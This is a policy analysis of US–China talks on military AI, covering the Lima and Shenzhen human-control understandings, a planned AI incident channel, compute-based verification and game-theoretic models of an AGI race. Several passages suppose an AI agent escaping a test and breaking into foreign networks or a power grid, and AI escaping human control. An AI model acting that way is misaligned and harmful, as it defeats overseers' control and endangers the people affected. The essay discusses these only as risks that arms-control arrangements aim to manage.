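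Two months later China accepted a narrower promise. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November and affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, as Nover notes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Seoul pledge could apply to interpreting a warning or drafting the president's options, but the Lima statement applies only to the decision itself, which may be why China could accept it.

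The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed in 2025. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel.

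The two governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Both texts establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

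Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and he added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's official news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Bessent's version may be accurate, since official summaries leave out a great deal, but the evidence for the specific military promise is his description of a private conversation.

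| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether AI may interpret warnings or propose options |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, according to Bessent | What counts as "major" or "involved" |

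It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. A 24 November commentary in Caixin by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as set for that month, and no report of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Wider agreements

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the promise has no timetable and that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply.

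The sentence about nuclear war has a discouraging history. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1985, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Although the invasion itself did not break the pledge, which covered only nuclear war, the pledge did not stop Russia from exploiting the fear of nuclear war.

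Larger forums have produced broader texts with less support from the states that matter most. The Seoul summit was part of a series that began in The Hague in 2023. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI, including one in 2025 on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but these are only recommendations. In national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States and Russia set out their own policies on human control, which no other state is obliged to follow.

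### A promise that costs nothing

The Lima statement rules out something neither president is likely to have wanted. A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give away the greatest power of the office. American commanders had already rejected the idea in public. The promise therefore required no change in behaviour, at least on the American side.

Such a promise also gives a rival little information. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing is secretly automating its retaliation. If Beijing would make the same promise either way, Washington's estimate should stay at 10%.

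The pledge is better evidence about automation meant to frighten enemies than about automation kept secret. A state that wants to frighten its enemies with an automatic response has to tell them about it, which it can hardly do while promising human control. A government that makes the promise therefore gives up some of the bargaining power that an automated threat could bring, unless it later breaks its word openly. But a state could build a backup like the Soviet Perimeter system without telling anyone, because the purpose of such a system is to retaliate after the leaders are dead. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is in any case not a party to the understandings between Washington and Beijing.

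Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the Lima statement helpful because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. This is a benefit if planners had been preparing for automated launches, since one state's fear of automation could push another to automate. But nobody has shown that China or the United States changed a system, a budget or a war plan because of the statement.

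The statement also does not cover warnings or advice from AI. If an AI raised a false alarm and the president chose a response from a list written by AI, both countries would still have kept the promise they made in Lima.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but seems to require less. "Control" suggests that a person can direct and stop the machine, while a person can be "involved" by approving a recommendation without time to examine it. Bessent even spoke of decisions that AI "makes". An officer who approved a long list of targets from the Maven system would count as involved, so the United States could probably have fought its 2026 war against Iran the same way even if the understanding had been in force.

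### Undefined words and uncheckable promises

The incident channel has a similar problem. The American announcement does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes. Washington had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but that still leaves a lot to each government's judgement. A government might report an AI agent that had escaped from a test and broken into foreign computers, but not the theft of a powerful model or a fault in its own missile-warning software. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what kind of notice each side would give.

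Without a definition of what to report, officials would have to decide during an incident whether to report it. They would be worried about embarrassment, revealing a weakness, and whether the other side would believe them, and these worries could lead them to delay.

Verification is even harder. Satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether software can send a launch order without a person. Inspectors could examine the program inside a command post, but engineers could replace it the next morning. A nuclear state would be unlikely to allow the inspection anyway, because it would show foreigners how to attack the system.

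None of the statements addresses the fear that a rival will reach AGI first. A country could honour everything its president said in Lima and Shenzhen while developing an AI that could find all of its rival's missiles, as long as a human still gave the order to destroy them.

### Talking while competing

Both governments describe AI as a contest they intend to win. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but warned against any "drift toward global governance". The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very hard for them to take aggressive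 action together (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

On the Monday of the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". That is believable, since the promise requires neither side to give anything up. The same claim would be much less believable about an agreement to slow AI development or open laboratories to inspection, because China could suspect that the US wanted to preserve its lead.

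Attaching AI to the trade negotiations brings regular meetings between senior officials, which the Geneva talks lacked, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and soybeans. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Treasury officials would not be the ones interpreting a missile warning, so the separate work on military communications may matter more for that, although the two governments have disclosed little about it.

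### What a message can change

Talks can still prevent a war that would start from a mistake. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, country A believes with probability *q* that its rival B has made a decisive breakthrough. If A would lose only 0.5 by attacking, it attacks when *q* is above 25%.

Suppose an alarming intelligence report has raised *q* to 40%, and B uses the incident channel to say the report is wrong. The denial achieves nothing if B would deny a breakthrough whether or not it had made one. B needs to offer evidence that would be harder to produce if it were lying, for example by letting A's experts question its engineers or see the results of agreed tests.

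Say B can supply convincing evidence 80% of the time if there is no breakthrough, and 20% of the time if there is one. Once A has seen it, the probability of a breakthrough is

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

This is below 25%, so A holds off. The channel has prevented an attack that both sides would have regretted. But if A asks and B produces nothing convincing, the same calculation gives

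(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

A is then more likely to attack than it was before it asked. An innocent B would be in this position one time in five, perhaps because its military refused to let foreigners question the engineers. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance what evidence each would provide, so that refusing to reveal some other secret would not look like an admission of guilt.

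If the breakthrough is real, the channel cannot solve the commitment problem, and an honest answer makes it worse by removing A's doubt. In the example, A would attack a confirmed breakthrough if its losses from attacking were below 3.5. Losses from nuclear retaliation would be far higher, so fear of retaliation would have to prevent the attack, because talks could not.

A channel is more obviously useful for accidents. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and disabled part of a Chinese power grid during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might think it was the first step of an attack, or sabotage of the kind expected under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Washington could call it an accident, but so would an attacker. Washington could also give Chinese engineers the technical details they needed to shut the agent down. An attacker would be reluctant to do that, so sharing the details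 would be better evidence of an accident than simply claiming it was one.

Information that governments share has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. A message to the Chinese commerce ministry could also fail to reach the operators who need it.

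Talks could also address fears before a crisis. Chatham House suggests that either government share its assessment of a particular AI system, including the dangers it sees, so that the other can comment or correct mistakes. China might explain, for instance, which American programs it thinks could locate its mobile missiles. Washington could then deny that a program had that purpose, though it would struggle to prove it. Raising the concern would also show Washington what China most feared losing, which is a reason to begin with systems that both sides already discuss in public.

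### When both sides fear the race itself

Researchers at RAND have used game theory to study whether countries racing towards AGI could do better by holding back. A small model of this kind, with invented payoffs, shows when communication could change the outcome.

Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, a country gets more by racing whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Talking doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

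Suppose that even one country racing could also cause a disaster affecting both, such as an AI escaping human control. If the expected loss is *k*, every outcome except mutual restraint becomes worse by *k*.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −*k* |
| Race | 5 − *k* | 1 − *k* |

If *k* is below 2, a country still does better to race, whatever the other does. If *k* is above 2, a country that is certain the other will hold back prefers to hold back too. But if the other is going to race, the disaster may happen anyway, so the country does better to race as well. Both countries would therefore like to cooperate, but each fears being the only one to do so.

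This is where communication matters. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *h*, it does better by holding back when

*h* > 1 ÷ (*k* − 1)

| Expected loss from disaster (*k*) | A country holds back if it thinks the other will with a probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Never |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 11 | 10% |

Talks can raise *h* by giving each side reasons to think the other will hold back. They can also raise each side's estimate of *k* if scientists from both countries look at the same evidence and conclude that the danger is greater than their leaders had thought. Exchanges about testing methods, which Bessent expects the dialogue to include, could help raise those estimates.

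The same table shows why talks might fail. If one government believes that *k* is 5 and the other that it is 1, the second will race regardless of what it hears, and the first will discover this if it listens carefully. Similarly, in Root's model of the rivalry between the United States and China, cooperation became possible only once the model included dangers to both countries. Neither model establishes the real value of *k*. Experts disagree widely about it, so a leader who wants to race can always find one who thinks it is small.

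### Defining human control

The smallest next step would be for governments to agree on what their existing promises mean. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

A useful definition of human control would have to describe something people do. For example, two governments could agree that no software may send a valid launch order without codes entered by a person, and that a leader must be told when an assessment came from AI. They could also require at least one officer to compare the assessment with the original sensor data. This last rule would address warning and advice, which the Lima statement does not cover.

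The five nuclear states recognised by the NPT set a modest precedent in 2015, when they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after several years of work. A similar glossary defining "human control" and "decision support" would stop governments from using the same words for different arrangements, though it would not restrain anyone by itself. It might also answer Russia's complaint that "meaningful human control" has no clear meaning in international law, if the complaint is sincere.

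The definitions would reveal almost nothing, but to demonstrate compliance a country would have to describe how a warning reaches its leader, who checks it and how long the checks take. An enemy could use that information to plan an attack that arrived before the checks were finished. Governments could instead train their own crews to the agreed standard and describe the exercises in general terms. Rivals could not verify that description, but having it would be better than having none.

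The channel for reporting AI incidents also needs an agreed list of events. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. A later agreement required them to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, so officers did not have to decide whether a launch was alarming enough to mention. An AI agreement could require notice of events such as the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent's escape into another country's networks. Governments would probably begin with a short list, because each report would reveal a failure of security or control to a rival, and perhaps how to exploit it.

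### Checking computing power

Agreements about AI development would need a way to detect cheating. The usual proposal is to monitor computing power, because advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But a rough calculation shows that counting chips is not enough.

Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, and a country declares a million AI chips, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Over a year, those chips could complete about 1.3 × 10²⁸ calculations. A run just over the limit would use less than 1% of that. Inspectors who knew exactly how many chips the country owned would still have to find out what almost all of them were doing.

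In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for this. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The chips' owners would keep records of each large training run, and inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the records. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of the million chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With that many chips, the run would take about 290 days, so inspectors could repeat the check several times.

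Fingerprints would spare a company from handing over the model itself, but it would still have to disclose where its chips were, when it trained its models and enough about its methods for someone to confirm the records. The list of locations would help a rival plan sabotage. The system would also miss chips that a government had bought secretly or never declared, so inspectors would need figures from manufacturers and help from intelligence agencies.

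The bigger difficulty is where to set the limit. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same computing power, so a ban above 10²⁶ calculations could leave some dangerous models legal. Reducing the limit tenfold would cover more of them, but a forbidden run would then use less than a thousandth of the country's capacity. Many more harmless projects would also have to be inspected. The treaty would need regular revision as algorithms improved, and either side could refuse each revision.

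Imperfect verification is still useful if it makes cheating so likely to fail, or so slow that others would notice, that a government prefers to comply. But even the mature methods of nuclear arms control depend on political will. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

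### Limits on development

A binding limit on how capable AI may become is the only proposal that deals directly with the commitment problem. If neither country is allowed to become dominant, neither has to trust a dominant rival to keep its promises. In the preventive-war example, the limit would keep A's share of the future close to half and remove its reason to attack.

The limit would work only if other countries discovered a violation early. Suppose a cheating state needs 12 months to turn a secret programme into a decisive lead. If inspectors catch it after three months, its rivals have nine months to restart their own programmes or apply pressure. If inspectors catch it after 11 months, its rivals have one month left and are as frightened and short of time as A was. AI that sped up its own development would shorten the 12 months, so inspections would have to become faster as the technology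 improved.

Inspectors would also have to learn what the AI could do by testing the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, inside the companies that built them, and to see how much of the research AI was doing. No other proposal would require so much disclosure. METR had close access to Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still found much of the evidence ambiguous. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Hangzhou, would get less help and arouse more suspicion. A joint team might run agreed tests and report only whether a model had passed or failed, but both governments would have to trust that the company had presented its best model.

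In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their companies would slow AI development, ABC News reported, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. An agreement with China could ease that worry, but Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and no official account of the dialogue mentions limits.

In a Caixin commentary, Abiri proposes a smaller step in which the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release, and governments could start without revealing military secrets. It would help most with dangers from products that anyone can use. A government seeking dominance would not need to release its best model, and a rule about releases would not apply to that model until it did.
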